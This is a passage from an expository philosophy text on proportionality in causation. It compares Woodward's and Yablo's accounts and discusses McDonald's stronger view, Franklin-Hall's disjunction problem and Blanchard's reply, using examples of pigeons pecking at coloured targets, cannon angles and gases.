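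| Variable | Merged pairs with different effects (omission) | Separated pairs with the same effect (redundancy) |
|---|---|---|
| SCARLET | 18 | 3 |
| WARM | 4 | 5 |
| RED | 0 | 0 |
| COLOUR | 0 | 21 |

The 2010 version requires zeros in both columns, while (P*) requires a zero only in the column for omission, which is why RED and COLOUR tie. The counts treat all pairs as equally important, and Woodward proposes no such measure. In these counts, most of SCARLET's errors come from the value "not scarlet", which is too general, as *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* also points out, although philosophers usually describe SCARLET as too specific.

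### The coarsest adequate variable is the effect renamed

Suppose we want the coarsest variable that omits nothing. It has to separate any two states with different effects, so it needs at least one value for each possible effect. If it has more, then two of its values have the same effect, and we can merge them without omitting anything. Once no such merger is left, two states have the same value of p exactly when they have the same effect:

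$$p(y_1) = p(y_2) \text{ if and only if } f(y_1) = f(y_2).$$

The values of the variable then match the values of the effect one to one, so mathematically the variable is a relabeling of the effect. RED matches PECK in this way, and the distance of the cannon's angle from 45 degrees matches the landing point, since each distance between 0 and 45 degrees gives a different landing point.

The explanation is still informative, because someone can check whether a target is red with no pigeon in the room, and a gunner can measure the barrel's angle before she fires. Nobody would learn much from hearing that the pigeon pecked because the target was of a kind that makes it peck. "Red" and "of a kind that makes the pigeon peck" group the ten colours identically, but only "red" lets someone identify or produce the cause without waiting for the effect. The condition on f and p does not distinguish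 between the two descriptions, so a good explanation must do more than satisfy it.

Woodward also worries that a variable might satisfy all his conditions and still be scattered across the system in a way that prevents anyone from measuring or manipulating it as a unit. He suggests requiring some kind of coherence, like that of a heat bath acting on all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way, but admits that he doesn't know how to state this requirement precisely.

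### Ambiguous interventions

An intervention on a coarse variable has to produce a specific fine-grained state. Someone who sets the target to "not scarlet" must choose a colour, and the result depends on her choice. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) call such interventions ambiguous.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, describes a hypothetical clinical trial that uses diet to keep one group of patients at a high level of total cholesterol and another at a medium level. The medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A total of 200 could be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 120 of LDL and 80 of HDL, and these would carry different risks. Dong concludes that the 20 per cent reduction is not the effect of total cholesterol,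 even if the trial was free of confounding and random error. Statistical adjustment can't solve the problem, because if researchers hold LDL fixed while they change the total, they are changing HDL. Dong proposes replacing the total with its two components.

Averaging can hide this kind of ambiguity. In an example by Shapiro and Sober (2007), a coarse state has two equally common realisers. One gives the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, so the average is 0.6. A second coarse state also gives the effect a probability of 0.6. Switching between the coarse states therefore makes no difference on average, although switching between their realisers can. Shapiro and Sober took this to show that a fine variable can make a difference when the coarse one does not. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* disputes this conclusion because an experimenter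 could bring about the first coarse state by always choosing the 0.9 realiser, and switching from the second state to the first would then raise the effect's probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

Woodward responds to ambiguity with a stricter alternative to (M*), which he labels (M**). It requires that *every* intervention that changes X from $x_1$ to $x_2$ also change Y from $y_1$ to $y_2$.

(M**) is still weaker than conditional irrelevance because it requires only one suitable pair of values. A variable with the values scarlet, blue and other satisfies (M**), since every change from scarlet to blue stops the pecking. But "other" covers three shades of red, which the pigeon pecks at, and five colours it ignores, so the exact colour matters whenever the variable has that value. Conditional irrelevance requires every value of the coarse variable to have a single effect, whichever fine state realises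 it, which means that f must be constant on each set of merged states.

Woodward regards (M*) and (M**) as two ways of making ordinary causal language more precise, neither more correct than the other. But he requires more than (M*) when he discusses coarse causes with finer-grained effects. For example, the temperature of a gas counts as a cause of something only if all, or almost all, of the molecular arrangements that realise a given temperature affect that thing in the same way. He treats this requirement that effects be unambiguous as a special case of conditional irrelevance. List and Menzies call a similar property realization-insensitivity.

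### Determinate effects and finer variables

An intervention effect is determinate if it is the same however the intervention is carried out. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* makes this notion central to its account and proves that if X makes a difference to Y and each value of X has a determinate effect, then the same holds for every refinement of X. A refinement of X is a variable with more specific values, where each value falls under some value of X and every value of X has at least one falling under it.

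This follows because each value of the refinement picks out some of the states that a single value of X merges. Those states all have the same effect, so any selection from them does too. Two values of X have different effects, so the more specific values under one also differ in effect from those under the other.

V is a refinement of RED, because scarlet falls under red and cyan falls under not red. A variable with the values scarlet and crimson is not a refinement, because neither value falls under not red. The theorem would fail for that variable, because the pigeon pecks at both colors.

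Although a finer variable can leave colours out, as V does, only coarsening can make a determinate effect indeterminate. For example, scarlet and cyan each have a determinate effect, but merging them produces a value that sometimes leads to pecking and sometimes does not. The account's preference for the coarsest such variable goes beyond conditional irrelevance, which establishes only that the coarser variable is no worse.

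This account builds on causal feature learning, which Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed for computer vision. They wanted to start from fine-grained data, such as the pixel values of an image, and find the feature that causes a given behaviour. If a self-driving car stops, for example, that feature might be a red traffic light. In their setting, f(y) is a probability distribution over the possible effects rather than a single effect, but the derivation above is otherwise the same.

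The method assumes a finest level of description at which every state has a determinate effect. The choice of this level is partly conventional. For the pigeon, it might be hue, measured in degrees from 0 to 360.

Chalupka and colleagues construct new variables from fine-grained data, whereas Dong asks whether researchers should keep using existing variables, such as obesity or race. Dong doubts that this question has a general answer, because interventions on such variables can be ambiguous for different reasons in different fields. With race, for example, people disagree about which underlying facts someone would have to change to intervene on it.

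### Gases and fluids

The standard scientific example is a gas. A full description gives the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule and more than $10^{24}$ numbers in all. Yet a handful of macroscopic variables account for much of what the gas does. In a simple ideal gas with N molecules and volume V, the pressure is

$$P = \frac{2N}{3V}\,\bar{K},$$

where $\bar{K}$ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule, which is proportional to the temperature. Countless arrangements of fast and slow molecules have the same average. In terms of the functions above, p takes the full molecular state to N, V and the temperature, and g takes these to the pressure.

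The molecular detail is irrelevant for almost all states, but there are exceptions. If every molecule moved exactly parallel to the side walls, the average energy could be the same, but the gas would exert no pressure on those walls. Woodward says that such states have measure zero, which means roughly that they occupy no volume in the space of all possible states.

Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff (1999), who discuss a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow even though it leaves out most of what the fluid's constituents do. If small-scale details always mattered, they write, a model of a bulldozer would have to include its quarks, a situation they call "model chaos". They attribute our good fortune in avoiding this to a separation of scales, meaning that what happens at one scale of length, energy or time is often largely independent of what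 happens at others.

Nothing guarantees such independence. A complete theory of the molecules could be true whether or not a few variables summarise their effect, and needing a simpler model doesn't make such variables exist. If no coarse variables summarise the effect, people with limited computing power may be unable to produce an explanation at all.

### When detail is nearly irrelevant

Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and suggests several ways to relax it. The fine detail might be irrelevant for almost all states, as with the gas, or only for the states that are likely to occur. It might matter only briefly, as when rapid fluctuations die down and leave the system in equilibrium. Or it might continue to matter, but so little that the coarse variables account for most of the variation in the effect.

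The last of these can be expressed numerically. Suppose the effect is now the number of pecks, and the pigeon pecks ten times at scarlet and crimson targets, nine times at maroon and cardinal ones, and never at the others. If an experimenter is equally likely to pick each of the ten colours, RED accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance in the number of pecks. If she uses only red targets, RED accounts for none of it, because RED never changes while the number of pecks still varies between nine and ten. Anyone who claims that finer detail is nearly irrelevant therefore has to specify the range of states and how often each occurs.

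Robertson calls the exceptions "deviant microstates". She imagines a pigeon that pecks at red targets unless the light has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. One remedy is to add a background condition that excludes this wavelength, which makes the exact shade irrelevant again. But finding the right condition may require studying the details that the coarse variable was supposed to make unnecessary. Whether to look for one depends on the explanation's purpose. "Smoking causes cancer" is precise enough for public health policy, but a doctor tailoring treatment to one patient may need to know about that patient's genes.

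Dong makes a similar point about biodiversity. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Biodiversity may still count as a cause of stability in a study that compares only habitats with similar interactions. Dong accepts some ambiguity of this kind in exchange for variables that are easier to measure and apply to more cases.

Woodward also acknowledges a disadvantage of relaxing the condition, which is that it allows somewhat ambiguous interventions. Relaxing it creates some difficulty for proportionality too. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo ask whether Woodward's theory ever recommends "lossy compression", which discards some information about what makes a difference because it seems insignificant. Taken strictly, (P*) favours RED less than a variable that distinguishes ten pecks from nine. Choosing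 RED anyway requires appealing to the other considerations that (P*) allows for, such as the drawbacks of a more complicated model. Woodward accepts that such drawbacks can play this role, but adds that how small or rare the neglected differences are is a fact about the world.

### Irrelevant to what?

Detail that is irrelevant to one effect can matter to another. Temperature and pressure account for much of a gas's behaviour, but explaining its specific heat, the energy needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree, takes quantum mechanics. Robertson finds the same pattern in birds. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate, but describing how they navigate requires quantum physics.

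As people add effects to explain, the coarsest adequate variable can only become finer or stay the same. The cannon's ball, for example, lands 866 metres away at both 30 and 60 degrees, but it is in the air for about 10 seconds at 30 degrees and 17 at 60. The gap between the angle and 45 degrees therefore captures everything relevant to the distance, but not to the time. A variable that does so for both effects must distinguish any two angles that give different distances or times. The coarsest such variable is the pair of distance and time. Every angle of the cannon gives a different pair, so no variable coarser than the angle itself is adequate.

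A coarse cause can also affect something small. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron, the voltage across the whole membrane influences whether individual ion channels open or close. Woodward takes the model to imply that, given this voltage, the exact arrangement of charges along the membrane makes no further difference to the channels or to the overall shape of the neuron's electrical pulse, even though the voltage varies from place to place. But the neuron's spatial structure does matter for explaining how its branches behave, and for this researchers use models that divide a single neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments.

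All of these comparisons take the effect as given and concern how finely to describe its cause. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) ask instead how finely to describe the effect of a given cause. They argue that existing accounts of proportionality do not settle this question, and that it raises difficulties that do not arise in the search for causes.

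## How Woodward's requirement differs from Yablo's

Yablo also took the effect as given and asked how finely to describe its cause, but he was trying to show that pains, beliefs and decisions can cause bodily movements even if brain states are already enough to produce those movements.

### The exclusion argument

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* introduces the problem with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*. Early one morning, a boy named Douglas points at things and gives orders from the top of his grandparents' house. Lights come on across the countryside, the courthouse clock booms and the sun rises. Douglas thinks he is making all this happen, but the clock's machinery guarantees the boom, so his orders contribute nothing to it.

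This reasoning relies on the exclusion principle: if factors distinct from X causally guarantee an outcome, then X is causally irrelevant to that outcome. The principle sounds harmless when applied to the clock, but it also applies to Douglas's finger as he points to the east:

- Earlier physical events, including those in his brain, causally guarantee that the finger will move.
- His decision to move it is distinct from those events.
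- By the exclusion principle, his decision is therefore causally irrelevant to the movement.

Yablo argues that the exclusion principle fails when a proposed cause is closely enough related to the factors that guarantee the outcome. He rejects the alternative of saying that the decision is a brain state, because he thinks it avoids the question of how mental states could have physical effects if they differ from physical states.

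### Determinables and determinates

A determinable is a property that things can have in more specific ways, and its determinates are those more specific ways. Red is a determinable, and scarlet and crimson are two of its determinates. Red is also a determinate of being coloured. Yablo extends the terms to events, so Socrates's guzzling the hemlock is a determinate of his drinking it.

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson targets. A target's being crimson guarantees that she will peck, and being crimson is a different property from being red. The exclusion principle then implies that the target's redness was irrelevant to the pecking, which is implausible. Yablo proposes that pain is related to the underlying brain state as red is to crimson. If so, the brain state doesn't make the pain irrelevant either.

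Several philosophers doubt that the comparison holds. *Determination and mental causation* develops a stricter account of determinates and argues that mental and physical properties don't satisfy it, whether mental events are identical to physical ones or mental states are dispositions. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, mental and physical properties fail a requirement that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do. Yablo could adopt a looser notion of determination, but the paper argues that his view would then no longer compete with existing theories of how the mental relates to the physical.

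### Yablo's definition

Even if the brain state doesn't make the pain irrelevant, someone who wants only one cause of a wince might still choose the brain state because they see no advantage in a non-physical cause. Yablo imagines this objection and replies that the pain may be more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out the definition that Yablo gave in 1997. It starts from a notion of screening off, which he defines by a counterfactual. A candidate cause c screens off another candidate c* from an effect e if e would still have occurred had c occurred without c*. He then defines three terms:

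- c is *enough* for e if c screens off all its determinates from e.
- c is *required* for e if none of c's determinables screens c off from e.
- c is *proportional* to e if c is both enough and required for e.

When the pigeon pecks at every shade of red and the effect is that she pecks, three properties of the scarlet target compare as follows.

| Property | Enough? | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Yes. She would have pecked at a slightly different scarlet. | No. She would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. |
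| Red | Yes. She would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. | Yes. She would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. |
| Coloured | No. She would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. | Yes, assuming that she ignores transparent targets. |

Only red is proportional, but the test doesn't always favour the more general candidate. *Part I* gives the example of a bridge that collapses when a bolt suddenly snaps. If the bridge would have survived a gradual break by redistributing the weight, the bolt's snapping is not enough for the collapse, and its snapping suddenly is the better candidate. If the bridge would have collapsed either way, the suddenness is unnecessary.

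The same reasoning applies to the wince as to the pecking. Suppose the person would still have winced if a different brain state had realised the same pain. Then the pain screens off the actual brain state, and Yablo considers the pain the better candidate for the cause.

The results depend on what counts as a determinate. If any event that necessitates another were a determinate of it, then a rock's being thrown and hitting a window would be a determinate of the rock's being thrown. The throw, however well aimed, would then not be enough for the window's breaking, because the window wouldn't have broken if the rock had been thrown without hitting it. Yablo's own wording is open to this difficulty, because he treats being red as part of being red and round, just as he treats it as part of being scarlet. *Part I* suggests avoiding the difficulty by counting one event as a determinate of another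 only if both concern the same time or place.

### Did Yablo make proportionality a condition of causation?

Eberhardt and colleagues read Yablo as holding that a causal claim is false if the cause is not proportional to the effect. This reading has some basis in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, where Yablo writes that "c causes e only if" c meets two conditions like those above, which sounds like a necessary condition.

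When Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992, he denied that it was necessary for causation. He wrote that between two candidate causes, "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred", and in 2003 he added that proportionality has to be traded off against naturalness. *Part I* quotes both remarks and treats the stronger reading, that causes must be proportional, as a mistake. The "only if" principle comes after a milder statement, that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible". Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, an earlier version of the same material, also reaches a comparative conclusion, that mental causes are "better placed" to have certain physical effects.

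In his blog post *Proportionality*, Woodward reports that Yablo considers the claim about scarlet false in the pigeon's case. This is compatible with the 1992 passage. Yablo can reject scarlet in favor of red here because red is an ordinary property that does better on both clauses. That doesn't commit him to saying that every disproportional candidate fails to be a cause.

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) do make proportionality a condition of causation. For them, as *Part I* explains, c is proportional to e when e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c did not. They assess these counterfactuals in other relevant situations as well as the actual one, since otherwise the first would be trivially true whenever c and e both occurred. If the relevant situations include a crimson target, scarlet fails the second condition, because the pigeon would still peck. On this view, the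 target's being scarlet then did not cause the pecking.

List and Menzies use their account to argue that the exclusion principle is false when causes are understood as difference-makers. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account. He also develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work and uses it to question their conclusion.

### Properties and variables

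Yablo's definition relates a particular event or property to a particular effect. For example, it relates the redness of this target to this pigeon's pecking. Woodward relates variables, so a claim about the variable RED also concerns what happens when the target is not red.

This difference matters for Franklin-Hall's counterexample to the 2010 requirement, the variable V with the values scarlet and cyan. If we apply Yablo's definition to the target's actual property, V adds no new candidate, because its actual value is scarlet, and red screens off scarlet whatever V's other value is.

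Woodward describes conditional irrelevance as a generalisation of Yablo's screening off, but it is more demanding in one respect. Yablo evaluates a counterfactual by considering the closest possible situation in which its condition holds. Suppose the pigeon pecks at scarlet, crimson and maroon targets but ignores cardinal ones. The actual target is scarlet. If it had been another shade of red, it would have been crimson, the most similar shade, so the pigeon would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet. It also screens off cardinal, because the actual target was already red without being cardinal, and the pigeon pecked. Red passes Yablo's test even though the pigeon ignores cardinal targets, unless we also count "red but not cardinal" as a determinate of red.

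Conditional irrelevance fails in this case because it covers every intervention that changes the exact colour while RED stays at red, and changing the target from scarlet to cardinal would stop the pecking. It also covers changes among non-red colours, which Yablo's clauses for the actual, red target don't address.

### Which candidates compete

Yablo compares a candidate cause only with its determinables and determinates, because a stronger principle he considers, "superproportionality", would rule out every cause that acts through an intermediate event, as most causes do. Superproportionality requires that a cause screen off every other candidate and that no other candidate screen it off. A thrown rock, for example, breaks a window by hitting it, and the window would still have broken if the rock had hit it without being thrown. The hit therefore screens off the throw, so if superproportionality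 were true, the throw would not be a cause of the breaking.

He supports this with what he calls "crude statistics". Suppose several events are candidates for the cause of an effect, and each is as likely as not to screen off any other. A candidate then has one chance in four of surviving a comparison with a given rival, because it must screen off the rival and the rival must not screen it off. For n candidates, Yablo puts the probability that none survives at

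$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1}\right)^n,$$

which is 56 per cent for two candidates and 99 per cent for six. The formula treats the candidates' fates as independent, although at most one candidate can survive. Correcting for this gives $1 - n\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1}$, which is 50 per cent for two candidates but still 99 per cent for six.

Woodward can drop the restriction to determinables and determinates because a candidate that does badly under his requirement is still a cause. He meant even the 2010 version to apply to many-valued variables that are not related as determinable and determinate. For example, he can compare a gas's temperature with the positions and momenta of its molecules without deciding whether the molecular state is a determinate of the temperature. The objection that brain states are not determinates of mental states therefore does not apply to his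 requirement.

### One cause or several

In Yablo's account, the pain and the brain state cannot both be the cause of the wince. He allows that an event too specific to be the cause may still be causally sufficient for the effect, and that one too general may still be causally relevant to it. For Woodward, anything that meets his minimal condition (M*) is a cause, so the pain and the brain state can both cause the wince. He uses proportionality to rank the explanations that cite them.

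This difference matters for mental states that are not proportional to their effects. *Disproportional mental causation* (Tiehen, 2011) argues that such cases are counterexamples to Yablo's account and to any other on which mental states compete with the physical states that realise them to be causes. If a mental state can cause something without being proportional to it, then a state can lose this competition and still be a cause. Woodward's account avoids this problem because it involves no such competition.

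Yablo, like Woodward, sometimes treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A candidate either meets each of Yablo's two clauses or does not, but he also calls one candidate "more proportional" than another, and says the pain is a better candidate "to the extent that" it screens off the brain state. Woodward specifies that what varies is how much of the dependence a claim leaves out.

### What too much detail costs

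The two accounts agree about the ordinary pigeon. Both prefer red to scarlet, and both prefer it to being coloured.

Woodward's and Yablo's requirements differ on a cause variable that Eberhardt and colleagues describe, whose values are scarlet, red but not scarlet, and not red. The first two values lead to pecking and the third does not. Under (P*), Woodward's current requirement, this variable ties with RED, as COLOUR did. Under Yablo's, the target's being scarlet was still not required for the pecking, because the pigeon would have pecked at another shade of red.

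Unlike Woodward, Yablo treats unneeded detail in the cited property as a defect even when someone specifies exactly which shades matter. Yablo's account can therefore favour the pain over the brain state, while Woodward's may rank them equally if someone can state exactly which brain states lead to a wince.

The cannon is harder to classify under Yablo's test. At 30 degrees the ball lands where it would have landed at 60. If "30 or 60 degrees" is a determinable of "30 degrees", it screens off the actual angle, and the angle is not required. If this property is too artificial to be a determinable, the angle may pass the test. Woodward does not have to settle this question, because the law relating angle to distance leaves out none of the dependence between them.

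### McDonald's case for the stronger view

Woodward's refusal to make proportionality a condition of truth has met resistance from within interventionism. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, keeps his 2010 definition but holds, with List and Menzies, that only proportional causes are genuine causes. Variables that satisfy a minimal condition like (M*) without being proportional are merely "causally relevant". She thinks this view seems to conflict with common sense only because philosophers have been careless about variables, and she proposes two constraints:

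- *Exhaustivity.* A variable must take at least one of its values, so the values must cover all the relevant possibilities.
- *Exclusivity.* A variable can take at most one of its values, so things that could occur together need separate variables.

The background assumptions of a causal claim, which McDonald calls its modal context, determine which possibilities are relevant. If the pigeon lives near a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, and we are talking about these chips, then V is exhaustive, and the pigeon would not have pecked had the chip not been scarlet. If chips can be any colour, V is not exhaustive, and this counterfactual is false. McDonald therefore holds that V and RED never really compete, because variables compete only if they are exhaustive relative to the same context.

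McDonald uses the constraints to answer the objection that her view makes many ordinary causal claims false. For example, Socrates drank hemlock and died. He would also have died if he had eaten a dozen hemlock leaves, so drinking hemlock seems too specific to be the cause. The first of McDonald's two replies is that someone who hears only that Socrates drank hemlock and died will assume that the alternative was not drinking it. In that context, he dies if he drinks hemlock and lives if he doesn't. She appeals to Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which lead listeners to assume that a speaker has mentioned everything relevant.

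Her other reply grants that Socrates could have eaten the leaves. He could have both eaten and drunk hemlock at the same meal, so exclusivity requires separate variables for eating and drinking. If we hold fixed that he doesn't eat any hemlock, then once again, whether he drinks it determines whether he dies.

The result changes if his jailer must give him either leaves or milk but can't afford both. The two are then alternative values of one variable, and McDonald concludes that his consuming hemlock is the proportional cause. She thinks this matches common sense, since he would have died whichever he received.

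These replies weaken one of Woodward's reasons for refusing the stronger view, namely that it rejects claims people ordinarily accept. But they work best when an example leaves the alternatives unspecified. In the standard pigeon example, listeners are told that the pigeon pecks at other shades of red, so they can't assume a context that excludes those shades. Here McDonald has to deny that the target's being scarlet caused the pecking, whereas Woodward is inclined to accept the claim as true but less informative. Intuitions about this case are divided, so they don't settle which view is right.

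Shapiro and Sober's counterexample is more damaging. Their variable X, which has the same effect at 3 and at 22, can satisfy both constraints, since it always takes exactly one value and can cover every relevant number. X still fails the 2010 requirement, so the stronger view implies that X is not a cause. McDonald could choose a context that excludes 22, but a gunner who can land the ball in the same place with the barrel at either 30 or 60 degrees has no reason to ignore one of the angles. The stronger view would then imply that the barrel's angle does not cause the ball to land where it does.

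Woodward's point that proportionality comes in degrees also still holds. If proportionality is a condition of truth, a claim that omits one shade of red and a claim that omits nearly all of them are both false. One could then rank false claims by how much they omit, but Woodward already uses proportionality to make that comparison.

Eberhardt and colleagues add their own reason for siding with Woodward. Suppose we ask what happens because the pigeon's food is scarlet. If only proportional causes are causes, the answer may be "nothing", even though someone who can produce only scarlet food can use it to make the pigeon peck. "Pecking" would be a more useful answer for anyone who wants to know what they can control.

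Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since McDonald's "causally relevant" covers much of what Woodward means by "cause". *Part I* suggests that the question is substantive only if we can understand causation independently, for example through its link with explanation or moral responsibility. The link with explanation doesn't favour McDonald's view, because Woodward can already say that a disproportional cause explains less.

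## The objection that disjunctive causes always win

Woodward's requirement favours claims that include as much as possible of what the effect depends on. Franklin-Hall argues that this preference goes too far, because the most complete cause variable lumps together every way the effect could have come about. Someone who learns that one of these ways occurred, but not which, learns very little about why the effect happened. She was criticising the 2010 version combined with exhaustivity, but her argument may also be a problem for the later versions, since omission is a fault under those too.

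### Franklin-Hall's argument

Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. But nobody did any of these things, and the pigeon pecked when it saw a red target.

Let ANY be a variable with two values. It is true if the pigeon gets a red target, food, a tickle or stimulation, and false if it gets none of them. The argument then runs as follows:

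1. Other things being equal, a cause variable is better if its values cover more of the circumstances that would bring about the effect or its absence. This is why RED is better than V, whose only values are scarlet and cyan.
2. Nearly every event could have come about in several ways. A bat or dynamite can break a vase, and whiskey or salmonella can make someone vomit.
3. Interventionists accept any variable with at least two values, so they must accept one that merges all these ways.
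4. ANY passes (M*), and its two values match those of PECK one to one, so it satisfies the 2010 condition as well as RED does.
5. ANY covers food, tickling and stimulation, which RED leaves out.
6. Therefore ANY is a better cause variable than RED, and a similar variable gives the best explanation of nearly every event.

Franklin-Hall thinks the conclusion is plainly wrong. Ecologists might explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes, but they would not offer as the explanation that there were either more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. She says that explanations at such a high level of abstraction suffer from "explanatory hypoxia". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* calls this objection the disjunction problem and credits several earlier writers with raising it, including Shapiro and Sober.

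The second premise is hard to deny. The first depends on which circumstances count, and Franklin-Hall includes every circumstance the laws of physics allow. She accepts that a defender might want a narrower range, but doubts there is a principled way to choose one.

She also considers a repair that uses stability, another virtue Woodward recognises. A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. Red targets cause pecking only if there is light and the pigeon's visual nerves work. The claim about ANY requires these conditions and more, such as moving air to carry the smell of food, so it is less stable. Perhaps the best explanation balances stability and coverage.

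She answers by building the conditions into the variable. The variable is now true when there is "a red target in good light with working visual nerves, or food in moving air, or …", with every condition filled in. No background conditions remain that could disrupt the relationship, so the new variable is as stable as possible and also covers everything, without a trade-off between the two.

### Several variables or several values

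Woodward (2018) replies that the disjunctive claim could refer either to several variables, each of which causes pecking, or to a single variable, ANY, that merges them. Franklin-Hall needs the second reading, but her description of the example fits the first.

Woodward uses nearly the same test as Franklin-Hall to tell separate variables from values of one variable. The test is whether every combination of values is logically or conceptually possible. A cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms, so these are two values of one variable. But a pigeon can be shown a red target, tickled, both, or neither, so RED and TICKLE are distinct variables. Food and stimulation are distinct for the same reason.

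The two readings correspond to different causal graphs. One has four arrows, which run to PECK from RED, FOOD, TICKLE and STIMULATION. The other has a single arrow from ANY to PECK. The graph with four arrows supports several inferences that the other does not:

- *Separate settings.* An experimenter can change the target's colour and decide independently whether to tickle the pigeon.
- *Correlations.* Causes that are independent of each other become correlated once we know their common effect. Suppose an experimenter flips one coin to choose a red or blue target and another to decide whether to tickle the pigeon, with no food or stimulation. The pigeon pecks in three of the four equally likely cases, and two of these three include a tickle. Given that it pecked, the probability of a tickle is therefore 2/3. If we also learn that the target was blue, the probability rises to 1.
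- *Interference.* A blindfold stops red targets from causing pecking but does not affect tickling. To represent this, we delete the arrow from RED and keep the other three. From the remaining graph we can infer that a blindfolded pigeon will still peck if someone tickles it.

With only the arrow from ANY, we can keep or delete the whole relationship, but we cannot represent the loss of one pathway. Woodward concludes that the claim about ANY omits dependences, so the claim with separate variables satisfies (P*) better. He adds that this agrees with statistical practice, since researchers who model pecking would normally enter the causes as separate variables in a regression equation rather than combine them.

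Merging effects loses information in the same way. In the smoking example, lung cancer and yellow fingers are independent among people with the same smoking habits, but someone who merges them into one variable with four values can no longer state this.

Franklin-Hall anticipated explanations with several variables and gave two reasons to exclude them. They would always favour the lowest level, and a defender of scarlet could use them too, by keeping the variable V and adding causal claims to cover everything V leaves out. But Woodward's criterion blocks the second move for the colours. Scarlet excludes crimson, so a variable for scarlet or cyan and another for crimson or blue are not distinct. The colours therefore belong together as values of one variable, whereas red targets and tickling belong in separate variables.

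### What the merged variable leaves out

The blindfold is essential to this reply. The table shows what the pigeon does when it gets no food or stimulation.

| Target | Tickle | ANY | Without blindfold | With blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | true | peck | peck |
| Red | no | true | peck | no peck |
| Blue | yes | true | peck | peck |
| Blue | no | false | no peck | no peck |

Without the blindfold, the pigeon pecks in all three cases where ANY is true, so the details ANY leaves out are conditionally irrelevant to pecking. With the blindfold, the pigeon may or may not peck for the same value of ANY, so ANY leaves out details that pecking depends on.

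Franklin-Hall's enlarged variable does better, giving the right answer in all eight cases, because it is true for a red target only if the pigeon can see. It can also give the right answer under any other interference, as long as its definition covers every condition that matters.

But unless an explanation that uses this variable also includes its definition, we cannot tell what a blindfold or a tickle would do. The definition lets us work out what would happen if someone blindfolded the pigeon and then tickled it, but only because it lists the separate causes and how they combine. An explanation that includes it is therefore the one with several variables, plus a name for the result.

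At best, then, the enlarged variable ties with the separate ones under (P*), which does not favor variables with fewer values, whereas Franklin-Hall's argument requires it to win. But (P*) alone does not explain what is wrong with the enlarged variable when the definition is included. Part of the answer may be that the variable suits only one effect. Food also reduces hunger, for example, and tickling presumably does not. In his reply to Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time. If hunger were among the effects, a variable that does not distinguish food from tickling would then omit a dependence.

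### Blanchard's defence

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, rejects the first premise of Franklin-Hall's argument. The "Goldilocks problem" is Weatherson's name for the problem of saying what makes an explanation neither too detailed nor too general. Blanchard starts from the idea that explaining an event means identifying interventions that would have changed it, and asks which interventions each claim identifies.

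RED preserves everything we can learn from V, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. But ANY loses some of what we can learn from RED. The claim about RED implies that changing only the target's colour would have stopped the pecking. The claim about ANY implies only that the pecking would have stopped if someone had made sure the pigeon got none of the four things. That claim could still be true if the pigeon pecked because of a tickle and a different target would have changed nothing.

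One might object that changing the colour would also have made ANY false, since nobody was actually feeding, tickling or stimulating the pigeon. Blanchard replies that this would not be an intervention on ANY, because an intervention takes complete control of a variable, and changing the colour leaves whether the pigeon is tickled up to whatever normally determines it.

He therefore revises exhaustivity. One explanation is better than another, other things being equal, if it correctly describes everything the other covers and also covers *alternatives*, meaning circumstances that can't occur together with those the other covers. RED ranks above V because it also covers crimson, which is an alternative to scarlet. The revised principle does not rank ANY above RED, because tickling can happen at the same time as a red target and so is not an alternative to it.

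It also does not rank RED above ANY. To get that ranking, Blanchard adds a principle he calls specificity, which penalises an explanation for merging the actual cause with distinct factors that would have made no difference. Changing the target's colour would have stopped the pecking, but preventing a tickle would not have, because there was no tickle. Blanchard thinks an explanation that cites ANY suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pecking.

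A broken window illustrates both principles. Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have broken it. "Faster than 3 metres per second" describes the cause better than a variable with the values 3.8 and 2, because it covers the alternative speeds. "Faster than 3 metres per second, or a bomb exploded nearby" is worse, because no bomb exploded and preventing one would not have saved the window.

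The argument here depends on the word "suggests." Strictly, the claim about ANY implies nothing false about tickling, because it leaves open which factor was responsible. But for the same reason, we can't learn from it which factor we would have had to change to prevent this pecking. That is a defect if the purpose of explanation is to identify such changes.

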